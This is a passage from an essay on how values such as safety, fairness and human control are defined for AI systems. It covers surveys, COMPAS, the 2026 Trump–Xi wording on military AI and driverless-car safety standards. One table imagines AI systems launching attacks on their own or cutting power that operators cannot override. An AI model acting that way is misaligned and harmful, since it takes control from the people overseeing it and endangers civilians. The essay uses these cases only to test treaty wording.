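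The survey also asked what developers should do when two values conflict. All three groups put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness.

Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political differences explain about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness. Among practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that the survey also could not show why people chose as they did.

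Three years later, developers seemed to have the opposite priorities. In July 2025, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft about AI tools for their own work. Reliability and safety came first at 85%, followed by privacy and security at 77% and transparency at 72%. Fairness and inclusiveness got 32% each, about half what random choice would produce. These developers were answering as users of a tool, and few people worry that their own code editor will discriminate against them, so the result doesn't show that practitioners had stopped caring about fairness. The answers also depended on the task. For a developer of average experience, the estimated probability of picking fairness was 17% for coding but 39% for work such as documentation and mentoring. One participant explained his choices by saying that "the basics aren't even done well". He had picked what current tools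 lacked most, which may differ from what he valued most.

Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions avoid some of these problems. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short scenarios, such as AI deciding legal cases. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall. Experts expected less risk and more benefit than the public did, which is a disagreement about what will happen. In their overall judgements, experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did, and this difference could persist even if both groups agreed on the facts.

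The gap is wider on consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals) and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted material without the owners' explicit consent. Support was 31% among practitioners and 4% among the public. Loakman and Lin note that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data can help their careers. They recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology, so the exact percentages shouldn't be treated as national figures.

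Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which includes an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults, reports that AI experts and the public differed widely in their enthusiasm for AI. Both groups, however, wanted more personal control over it and worried that regulation would fall short.

A company that asks a language model what the public wants may get a misleading answer. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared models' ratings of AI values with those of the American public and practitioners. The models rated most values higher than people did, but ranked safety second to last and human autonomy last. Among the public, only privacy received more "extremely important" ratings than safety.

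### The same word on different cards

Respondents were often weighing different things, though all these comparisons assume they were weighing the same thing. Carroll and colleagues told participants that a fair system lets people appeal its decisions, while Jakesch and colleagues put appeal under accountability. A loan applicant who mostly wants a way to challenge a refusal would raise the score for fairness in the first study and for accountability in the second. The high score for fairness in the loan setting may reflect a wish for appeals as well as a fear of bias.

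The three studies also classify reliability differently. The American survey treats it as part of safety, the Microsoft survey puts it alongside safety under one heading, and the four-country experiment places it under trust. Safety ranked first in both surveys, while non-maleficence, its nearest equivalent, ranked fifth in the experiment. Because the categories differ, these rankings don't show whether the groups differ in how much they care about avoiding harm.

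Even within one study, the description of a principle can combine things that people value differently. Carroll and colleagues described transparency as including both simple explanations of decisions and public source code, but someone may want the explanations and have no use for the code. People also don't always use the definition they are given. The nursing-home resident, for example, read confidentiality into a card about trust.

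A choice experiment can also avoid the disputed word, as suggested for the mother and daughter, by describing imaginary robots that differ in concrete features, such as whether the resident can switch the camera off. The results would apply only to robots of that kind, but this matters less than it may seem, because the weights people give to general principles already differ between a clinic and a bank.

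### What people choose and what they do

Even when everyone understands the question in the same way, the answer can depend on the method. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, when they tried two methods on the same 795 European job seekers. They asked about a scheme for checking hiring software for discrimination, in which applicants would donate sensitive details such as ethnicity, encrypted so that no single organisation could read them. Participants first chose between versions of the scheme in five rounds, then ranked its seven features directly.

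The privacy protection mechanism came first in the ranking, and payment came last. But in the choices, payment came first, with 23.6% of the total importance, followed by where the data would be stored (20.3%), the fairness objective (19.2%), and the privacy mechanism (15.1%).

Participants ranked privacy first, but payment influenced their choices more, perhaps because of the options they were given rather than a hidden preference for money. In this kind of analysis, a feature's importance is the gap in value between its best and worst versions, divided by the sum of those gaps for all features. Payment ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card. Both versions of privacy protection included anonymisation and encryption, and the better one only added split storage. If the worse version had left the data unprotected, privacy would probably have scored much higher. Participants may have ranked privacy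 first because they were thinking about losing it altogether, which was not an option in any of the choices.

He and colleagues call the importance inferred from choices "revealed", but participants handed over no data, so their choices are also statements about a hypothetical situation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work and note that people who value privacy still use services that put it at risk. Their systems also had no prices and did not differ in accuracy. The coefficients therefore can't show how many wrong diagnoses a patient would tolerate for better privacy, although performance was among the American public's top choices when it was included.

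Behavior can also be misleading. The care company would learn more by lending residents robots with a camera switch and counting how often they used the switch than by giving them a questionnaire. But a resident who leaves the camera on may be content with it, may have forgotten about it, or may be unable to find the switch.

The measures researchers publish also suggest which principles they put first. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sorted 791 published measures of AI ethics under the same eleven headings and found about 90% of them under fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, the four principles with the highest overall coefficients among users. The other seven principles shared the remaining tenth. They include responsibility, the only principle that mattered to the largest group of users, and non-maleficence, which came first in medicine. Some of this imbalance may reflect which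 principles are easiest to measure.

### Majorities and minorities

An average near 50% can hide strong disagreement between groups. If two systems differ only in that one offers non-maleficence and the other offers privacy, applying the logit formula to each of the four user groups and weighting the results by group size gives the privacy system about 52% of choices. But it would win about 81% of choices in the privacy-centric group and about 20% in the safety-conscious group, while everyone else would split almost evenly. A designer who followed the total would give the safety-conscious group the system it didn't want, to satisfy a majority made up mostly of people with little preference.

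Following the majority's priorities can harm people with more at stake. Checking a system for discrimination may require developers to collect sensitive data such as ethnicity, and most of the people Jakesch and colleagues surveyed put privacy ahead of fairness when the two conflicted like this. Respondents who had experienced discrimination were more likely to put fairness first. If developers didn't collect the data, they could miss the discrimination that these respondents were worried about.

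Some principles also concern what people are owed regardless of anyone's preferences. In the four-country experiment, dignity, which was described as including respect for human rights, ranked seventh. Solidarity, which included respect for workers' rights, ranked last, but participants were choosing as customers, and the affected workers had no say. Jakesch and colleagues warn against deriving an "ought" from their results, and Choudhuri and colleagues insist that all eight of their principles remain essential.

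Carroll and colleagues are more willing to let preferences guide design, and suggest that developers of health systems can give sustainability and solidarity lower priority. Their reason is that voluntary guidelines appear to have changed little in how companies build AI, whereas evidence that customers want privacy gives a company a commercial motive to provide it. This is a good argument for doing more of what customers want, but it doesn't help people whose interests customers overlook, so something else, such as law or a fixed minimum standard, has to protect them.

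Above such a minimum, survey results are a reasonable guide to decisions a company has to make for everyone at once, but their usefulness depends on who was sampled. Only seven of the 795 people in the job-seekers' study were 65 or older, and 139 of the 829 in the four-country experiment were 50 or over, so neither offers much evidence about an 81-year-old living alone. A survey of people in her position could help the care company decide whether the bathroom camera should be on or off when the robot arrives, but it wouldn't give the company permission to keep the camera on after she has asked to have it turned off.

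## Choosing one definition and justifying it

The care company can use interviews and surveys to learn what people mean by "safe" and roughly what they would give up for it. The company still has to choose one meaning for its contracts and test plans, and the most popular one may be a poor choice. If most families think a robot is safe as long as it never bumps into anyone, their definition won't cover a resident who lies on the bathroom floor all night.

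### Describing a word or redesigning it

A dictionary writer describes how people use a word, and is wrong if people don't use it that way. A regulator or company that defines a word decides how people should use it for some purpose, so the definition can be useful or harmful even if nobody has used the word that way before. Philosophers call this second activity conceptual engineering. A familiar example is the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which excluded Pluto and wasn't meant to report how the public used the word.

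The work has five steps:

1. State the purpose that the word should serve.
2. List the conceptions that people hold or have proposed.
3. Test each conception on cases, especially awkward ones.
4. Choose the conception that serves the purpose best, and record the reasons.
5. Link the chosen conception to something measurable.

Suppose the care company wants the word "safe" to help people live alone without serious injuries that somebody could have prevented or treated early. A robot that only had to avoid injuring anyone could stand still beside a woman who has broken her hip, while one that only had to help in time could crush her foot on its way to the bathroom. The company needs both conceptions, and could cover camera access in its definition of privacy. If it instead wanted residents to trust the robot enough to leave it switched on, camera access would probably belong under safety too.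 Much of the argument over a definition is therefore about the first step, choosing its purpose.

Describing current usage still matters, because a definition that departs too far from it describes a different concept. The company could define "safe" as "cheap to insure" and test for that precisely, but the word would mislead families who read it in a brochure.

### From a purpose to a number

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, apply this method to impact assessments, in which an organisation estimates how an AI system will affect people. They call a concept's purpose its "normative function", meaning the reason the concept is worth having. This can differ from what the word does in practice. In a society that punishes some groups more harshly than others, talk of "justice" may help to sustain the inequality, but nobody should choose a conception of justice for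 that effect.

Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with invented figures, in which 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second could repay a loan. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to exactly those people, so its approval rates would be 80% and 40%. One possible measure of fairness, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates. If the bank achieved this by approving 80 people in each group, it would have to lend to 40 people in the second group who couldn't repay. The false positive rate, here the share of those unable to repay who get a loan anyway, would be zero in the first group and 40 out of 60, or 67%, in the second.

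Buijsman and Veluwenkamp choose between the two measures using a conception of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they bring the greatest benefit to the people who are worst off. Liu and colleagues found in computer simulations that defaults can hurt a disadvantaged group more than the extra loans help it, so the bank should compare false positive rates. The same conception supports different measures in other settings. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may well do the most damage, so false negatives matter more. In hiring, Rawls's demand for equal opportunity takes priority, so the test is whether an applicant's social background affected the decision.

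A different purpose can justify a different definition. Baumann and Loi, whose work Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss, start from the idea that insurance exists to share costs, and derive two conceptions of a fair premium. Under "risk solidarity", everybody shares all the risks equally, as in some health insurance. Under "chance solidarity", people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck. If one group of drivers causes €300 of damage a year on average and another €500, charging everyone €400 is fair under risk solidarity, but under chance solidarity it overcharges the safer group by €100. Chance solidarity leads to a measure called sufficiency, which requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected damages, whichever group they belong to.

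A single term, such as fairness, sometimes needs several measures. A firm that gave out jobs by lottery would treat all groups equally, but most applicants would call it unfair because it ignored their merits. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would split fairness here into the distribution of jobs and the procedure for awarding them. They would reject an arbitrary split, such as one between procedures whose names start with A to M and all other procedures, because it would teach us nothing about justice.

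The choice of Rawls is the least well supported step in the loan example. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that the earlier work they rely on adopted his conception because it was influential, without defending it. They also say that fairness serves to promote social harmony and trust, a function so broad that supporters of either kind of solidarity could claim their conception fulfils it. They expect such disputes to remain difficult in practice, and recommend that assessors at least disclose which conception they chose and why. Disclosure doesn't prove the bank right, but it lets a critic challenge the choice of Rawls, the simulations or the measure separately.

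### The definition people endorse and the one they use

A group can agree on one definition and keep using another. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes this difference with two terms from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The *manifest* concept is the one people believe they apply, and the *operative* concept is the one that determines how they apply the word to particular cases. The article is about AI safety as a research field rather than safety as a property of a machine, but the distinction applies to both.

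Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that in practice researchers often use a narrower concept. Some treat the field as concerned mainly with catastrophes caused by future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out much philosophy and policy. The evidence comes mostly from published definitions and mission statements, which show how people describe the field. Records of which papers conferences accept and which grants get funded would be better evidence of the concept researchers use in practice.

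They test all three conceptions against two purposes to decide which one the field should adopt. The first is to explain what the field's central research has in common. The catastrophic conception excludes most technical work, such as making models resist malicious inputs, because that work uses present systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power isn't engineering, so a conception limited to engineering excludes it. Nearly everybody counts both kinds of research as AI safety. The catastrophic conception also separates problems that share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from.

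The second purpose is to reduce harm, and here Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is weaker than it is on the first. They imagine three research communities, one for each conception, and conclude that the community with the broad conception would prevent the most harm because it ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. This comparison is too easy because it assumes that the broad community sets its priorities well, while the other two work under a restriction. Real funders with a broad definition might come to favour harms that are easy to measure, and a narrow definition could protect work on rare disasters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would still get priority if it deserved it, but this assumes that funders can tell when it does.

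Even the broad conception doesn't cover everything people want from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work that seeks justice for people whom AI has harmed, and transparency that people value for its own sake, so accountability and transparency still need definitions of their own. A definition of the field also might not last, because the meaning of "safety" has broadened over time.

The care company's definition can also differ from its practice. Its brochure might define safety as freedom from avoidable harm, while its incident form has a box for collisions but none for missed falls. Staff who fill in the form every day will learn the narrower definition.

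### Contested concepts and a risk score

Some disputes over a word may never end, even among people who understand each other. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such words "essentially contested concepts" and gave art and democracy as examples. Each of these words expresses approval of something complex. People can reasonably disagree about which of its parts matter most, and its proper form may change with circumstances. Each side knows that others reject its usage, yet all of them claim to follow the same tradition or example. The word "bank" doesn't qualify, because people who use it for the side of a river don't think it's wrong to use it for a place that holds savings.

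Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, describe fairness as contested in this way and trace its meaning in several disciplines. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, such as refusing credit because of someone's marital status, from disparate impact, such as a neutral-looking rule about postcodes that mostly excludes one ethnic group. Due process adds a right to see the evidence and challenge it. Many social scientists doubt that anyone can simply remove race from a calculation, because it has already shaped where people live and how the police treat them. Computer scientists usually want a property they can calculate, but an unfair process can satisfy such a property. For example, a firm that chose 80% of its male applicants on merit and 80% of its female applicants at random would achieve demographic parity.

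These meanings collided over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on its use in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not re-arrested within two years, the tool had rated black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant the same risk for everyone. Both could be right about the numbers, as this invented example with 100 people in each group shows:

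| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, re-arrested | 42 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Rated low-risk | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, re-arrested | 8 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Never re-arrested | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 18 (36%) | 6 (9%) |

A high-risk rating means a 70% chance of re-arrest in both groups, which is the kind of fairness Northpointe had in mind. But people in group A who are never re-arrested are about four times as likely to get that rating as their counterparts in group B, which is what ProPublica objected to. Because the groups have different overall re-arrest rates, 50% and 30%, no imperfect score can satisfy both definitions completely.

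Mulligan and colleagues argue against rigid definitions and, instead of choosing one, offer a set of questions. These include what fairness is for in this setting, whom it protects, and whether people are assessing the score, the judge's decision or the whole process before trial. The last question matters a good deal because even a perfectly fair tool could be part of an arbitrary process. The sociologist Angèle Christin found that probation officers altered the information they entered until the tool gave the score they thought a defendant deserved.

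Questions like these can keep people from misunderstanding each other, but a court that uses the score still has to accept one pattern of errors. If it doesn't define fairness, it accepts whichever pattern the vendor built in. Disagreement over a concept is therefore a poor reason to avoid choosing a definition, but it does justify recording who made the choice and letting the people affected challenge it. A definition is best only for a stated purpose, and they may reject that purpose.

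### Whether the measure fits the concept

An organisation that has chosen a conception may still end up measuring something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. A test can give perfectly consistent results and still lack construct validity, as a bathroom scale would if someone used it to measure height.

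COMPAS has this problem as well as the dispute over error rates. Courts want to know whether somebody will commit another crime, but the data record only arrests. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, people there are more likely to be arrested than people who behave identically elsewhere. Equalising the error rates would not fix this, because the errors are also measured against arrests. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a similar failure in American healthcare, where a widely used algorithm gave black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, and the health system had spent less on black patients.

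Researchers usually check construct validity in several ways. For the care robot, where the measure is the time from a staged fall to an operator's alert, they could ask:

- *Does it cover the whole concept?* The staged falls should include slow ones as well as sudden drops.
- *Does it agree with other evidence?* Robots that score well should also miss few of the real falls that carers record.
- *Does it mostly track something else?* The times might depend on the speed of the flat's internet connection rather than on the robot.
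- *Does it predict what it should?* Residents whose robots score well should spend less time on the floor after a fall.

Somebody has to say which conception of safety the measure is for before any of these checks can begin. Stopping distances are a valid measure of whether the arm will hurt someone, but they don't measure the risk of falls. A company can even exploit this gap. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point to greenwashing, in which firms publish accurate figures about the parts of their environmental record that look good.

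### How exact a definition should be

One reason to choose a precise definition is that it makes requirements easier to test. An inspector can check whether an operator learns of a fall within 60 seconds, but not whether the robot is "reasonably attentive". Two inspectors using the same threshold should also reach the same verdict on robots that perform alike, even if different manufacturers made them, and the manufacturers can work out that verdict in advance. IEEE 7001, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, uses a stated definition so that assessors can give such verdicts. Shared terms also help people communicate, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists harmonised terminology among its priorities for AI security.

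An exact definition can fail in cases its drafters didn't foresee. If the resident has a stroke in her armchair, she has not fallen, so a robot that ignores her still meets the 60-second requirement. Manufacturers may also design for the test, for example by training the robot on the kinds of fall that inspectors stage. A vaguer principle, such as that a resident in trouble should get help, covers the stroke without being rewritten.

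Vagueness also lets people who disagree sign the same text. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a similar idea, which he called "incompletely theorised agreements". For example, people can agree to protect an endangered species although some care about the animals and others about possible medicines. Because they don't need to agree on the reasons, they can cooperate without anyone giving up a deeply held belief.

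Sunstein's argument gives less support to vague AI principles than it may seem to. He mainly had in mind people who agree on a particular result for different reasons, as the mother and daughter do when they accept a pressure-sensitive floor mat, one for privacy and the other for safety. In most lists of AI principles, people agree on an abstract word but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Sunstein discussed that pattern too, and constitutions rely on it when they guarantee free speech or equality, but they usually have courts to settle the cases later. Two governments that both endorse "safety" usually have no court to decide what it requires.

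A care company can keep the principle open and make the requirements exact, as long as nobody mistakes the requirements for the whole principle. Mulligan and colleagues treat statistical measures of fairness this way, as conditions that it may be unreasonable to violate rather than as specifications of fairness. The 60-second rule would then be a minimum, and the robot that ignored a stroke could pass it and still be unsafe. Manufacturers lose some certainty, because passing every test no longer guarantees that a robot will be judged safe. Somebody also needs the authority to add a requirement when a new case comes up.

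### "Human control" after the Shenzhen talks

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and discussed AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It doesn't define control, mention military uses, or attribute any remark about AI to Trump. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, had already linked the phrase to Xi's visit to Washington in September.

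The American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as announcing an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In the same interview, he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision AI makes, while the second covers only the launch of major operations. Both require only involvement, which is weaker than control, since a clerk who types in the coordinates is involved without controlling the decision.

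The two governments don't always use the same name for the technology either. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's November report still uses "AI". The difference is probably only in the label, but a government that wanted to exclude an older targeting program could argue that the program was never superintelligent.

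Four hypothetical cases show how far the wordings differ:

| Case | A human is involved in any military decision | A human is involved in launching any major operation | AI always remains under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system starts a major attack on its own | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A general orders an attack, and an AI system picks the targets without asking anyone | Breach | No breach | Depends on whether he can follow and stop it |
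| An officer approves 200 AI-chosen targets in an hour without checking them | No breach, if approval counts as involvement | No breach | Breach, if control requires understanding |
| An AI system cuts off a city district's electricity, and its operators can't override it | Not covered | Not covered | Breach |

All three wordings forbid only the first case. That prohibition is still useful, because an AI system that starts a war is probably what most people fear when they hear the phrase, and the two governments may well want to prevent it for different reasons. The case of the officer with 200 targets is harder and more likely to occur.

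To settle that case, we would go back to the purpose of human control. If it is meant to stop a war from starting by mistake, the person approving an attack needs enough time and information to refuse. The definition could require that a named officer see the evidence for each target and have a minimum time to reject the target. If the purpose is only to ensure that somebody answers for the attack, the officer's name on the order might be enough. The obvious indicator for the first purpose is how often officers refuse, but its construct validity is doubtful, because a refusal rate of zero could mean either that officers approve everything without looking or that the system's recommendations are good.

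Leaving the phrase open probably made agreement easier. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. He might therefore have rejected a text with thresholds and inspections. Verifying a precise rule would also require each military to show the other its targeting records, which neither would be keen to do. But without more detail, each government can interpret the phrase to fit what its forces already do. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

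The vagueness is easier to defend if the two governments have somewhere to work out the details. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two possible places among the results of the September summit: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. To use the channel, officials in both countries will have to decide what counts as an incident, and they could first consider whether to report the case of the officer who approved 200 targets in an hour.

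## Defining safety: the case of driverless vehicles

Car engineers have less freedom to leave "safe" undefined than the American and Chinese governments had with "human control", because engineers have to decide which vehicles may go on the road. They wrote a definition into a technical standard before the first driverless taxis opened to the public. Driverless vehicles have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, and people judge that record by at least four definitions of safety.

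### Four definitions and who uses them

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, examined the United Nations, European Union, German and British rules for approving automated vehicles. None of the rules explicitly defines safety, so the reviewers inferred its meaning from the requirements. They distinguish absolute notions of safety, which allow no risk, from relative ones, which allow some.

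| Definition | A vehicle is safe if | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | It endangers nobody | Everyday speech, parts of German regulation |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Its remaining risk is one society would accept | Car safety standards, UN and EU rules, the US road safety regulator |
| Freedom from intolerable risk | Its remaining risk is below a stated limit | Engineers in general |
| Positive risk balance | It causes no more harm than human drivers | Companies in their public statements, parts of German regulation |

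ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of a physical injury with its severity, and it is unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The standard covers only harm from malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from vehicles that work as designed but whose design is inadequate. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of software that fails to recognise a construction worker because its training data included too few people in yellow clothing, although nothing in the car has broken.

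In practice, manufacturers list the hazards and reduce each one until its risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 doesn't require them to add up the remaining risks. Suppose a vehicle has 1,000 unrelated hazards, each of which injures someone once in 500 million miles. Each looks negligible, but together they cause two injuries per million miles. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, recommends summing the risks and also counts damage to property, animals and the environment. It leaves the acceptable total to the developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

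Nolte and colleagues say engineers generally define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, which hardly differs from the previous definition. Both definitions allow for the fact that a complex machine will sometimes fail, and neither can be applied until someone states how much failure is acceptable. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, explain that the risk can't fall to zero because developers can't foresee everything that happens on a public road, so their requirements and tests will always have gaps. A car could avoid most of the remaining risk by staying still, but it would then be useless as transport.

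Under the UN and EU rules, risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When companies assess positive risk balance, they usually compare their vehicles with the average driver instead, and that average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. If average drivers caused 2.0 injuries per million miles and careful ones 1.2, a fleet that caused 1.5 would have a positive risk balance but fail the UN test.

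German regulation mixes several of these standards. One paragraph of the 2022 regulation on autonomous vehicles requires that their operation not endanger life and limb, and another requires the authorities to revoke a permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, these two paragraphs forbid driverless vehicles. A third paragraph allows risk up to the level typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for evidence that the vehicles are safer than human-driven ones. Engineers therefore have to choose whether to design for no risk, the same risk as human drivers, or less risk than human drivers, and may learn only from a court whether they chose correctly. The German word *Sicherheit* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security.

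In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the definition of safety matters mostly after something has gone wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts against vehicles that break a federal standard or have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It looks for a specific fault or pattern of incidents. Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically considered whether a vehicle does more or less harm overall than human drivers.

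### Limits that an average cannot express

There is a serious moral argument for positive risk balance. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well that doctors stop its trial early, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone the placebo. If the vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers do, every month of delay in deploying them leads to preventable injuries.

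Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, accept that fewer injuries are better but argue that "safe" should mean more than this. They would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*, which are limits that the people affected place on a vehicle's risk or behaviour. Positive risk balance can be one constraint and absence of unreasonable risk another. A vehicle has to meet all of them, so an excellent average safety record can't make up for breaching another constraint.

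One of these constraints concerns who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine automated driving that halves all road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. Koopman's later *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a more extreme example, in which American road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that judging safety by total deaths allows gains for some people to outweigh losses for others, and that most of us would refuse to call those cars safe. Pedestrians also have a complaint that passengers don't, because they never chose to use the service.

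Another constraint is that the vehicle must not drive negligently. Regulators have overseen a recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Suppose a study found that rolling through reduced rear-end collisions and prevented more injuries than it caused. Koopman and Widen think people would still see an unreasonable risk in software that routinely breaks traffic law, and if the car hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected, its maker could be liable for negligence. One could argue that the law should change if rolling stops prevent injuries, but until it does, other road users will rely on cars stopping.

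Crash statistics omit some harms. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in the way. A robotaxi that stops in its lane when its software can't handle a situation reduces its own risk of a collision, but increases the danger to people waiting for a fire engine it blocks. Nobody showed that any of these incidents caused an injury, which is partly why injury rates are a poor way to detect the problem.

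ISO's wording already refers to society's moral concepts, so a manufacturer could treat all of this as unreasonable risk without a new definition. Koopman and Widen reply that a company trying to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading the text permits. Nolte and colleagues are not fully persuaded, because established definitions of risk can already cover more than physical harm and Koopman and Widen's new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. They prefer to define harm as the violation of something stakeholders value, such as health, mobility or obedience to the law. The two groups want to cover much the same cases, but Koopman and Widen's constraints have a practical advantage. An inspector can check whether a fleet injures more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, whereas a violation of stakeholders' values must first be made measurable.

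Koopman's later list of constraints also includes defensive driving, conformance to industry standards and no increase in the risk of the transport system as a whole. The last constraint stretches the meaning of "safety" considerably. A robotaxi that never hit anyone could fail it by being cheap and drawing passengers away from buses, which are safer per mile. That would be a good reason for a city to tax robotaxis or support its buses, but an odd answer to a passenger who asked whether the car was safe. Koopman wants the people affected to have a say in each threshold, but he doesn't explain who decides when they disagree.

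### A fleet that passes on average and fails pedestrians

The difference between the average test and the risk-transfer test is easiest to see with numbers. These are invented, and show injuries per million miles:

| People injured | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.4 | 0.7 | +75% |
| Everyone else | 1.6 | 0.3 | −81% |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | −50% |

The fleet has a clearly positive risk balance because it halves the number of injuries. Over 100 million miles, it would injure 130 fewer people in vehicles or on bicycles than human drivers would, but 30 more pedestrians. It therefore fails a test that forbids any substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group.

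A weighted average could count pedestrian injuries more heavily. The fleet has 1.3 fewer injuries per million miles among everyone else and 0.3 more among pedestrians, so it would score worse overall only if one pedestrian injury counted for more than about 4.3 others. Koopman rejects any such weighting, because it would let a company offset extra pedestrian injuries with reductions elsewhere.

If a strict limit kept this fleet off the road, there would be 100 more injuries for every 100 million miles that people drove instead. Many pedestrians are also passengers, and someone who rides far more than she walks might be safer with the fleet than without it. The limit is easiest to defend when the company could remove the extra injuries with a modest change, perhaps by making its cars slow down near crossings, because the choice is then between this fleet and a better one. If the company couldn't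 do this, I don't think the pedestrians' objection would obviously outweigh the injuries to everyone else.

Whoever applies the test also has to name the groups in advance. If a critic compares a fleet with human drivers across 20 independent groups, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one group will look worse off, even when the fleet is no more dangerous to any of them. Pedestrians, cyclists and children are obvious choices. A group that someone identifies only after looking at the crashes should count as a reason to investigate.

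### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most under any of these definitions, but they are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. Roughly 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a new fleet kills nobody in its first 10 million miles, that is very little evidence that it is safer than average human drivers, since they would probably have killed nobody over that distance either.

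The calculation is short. Suppose deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the death rate per mile, r, at which a fleet would have a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death. At any higher rate, the chance would be lower still. Setting this chance, e^(−rn), to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. To bring it down to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million, miles without a death.

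One death raises the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to about 570 million. Even a safe fleet can easily have a death by chance. The probability of completing 273 million miles without one is 5% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for a fleet twice as safe, and 74% for a fleet ten times as safe.

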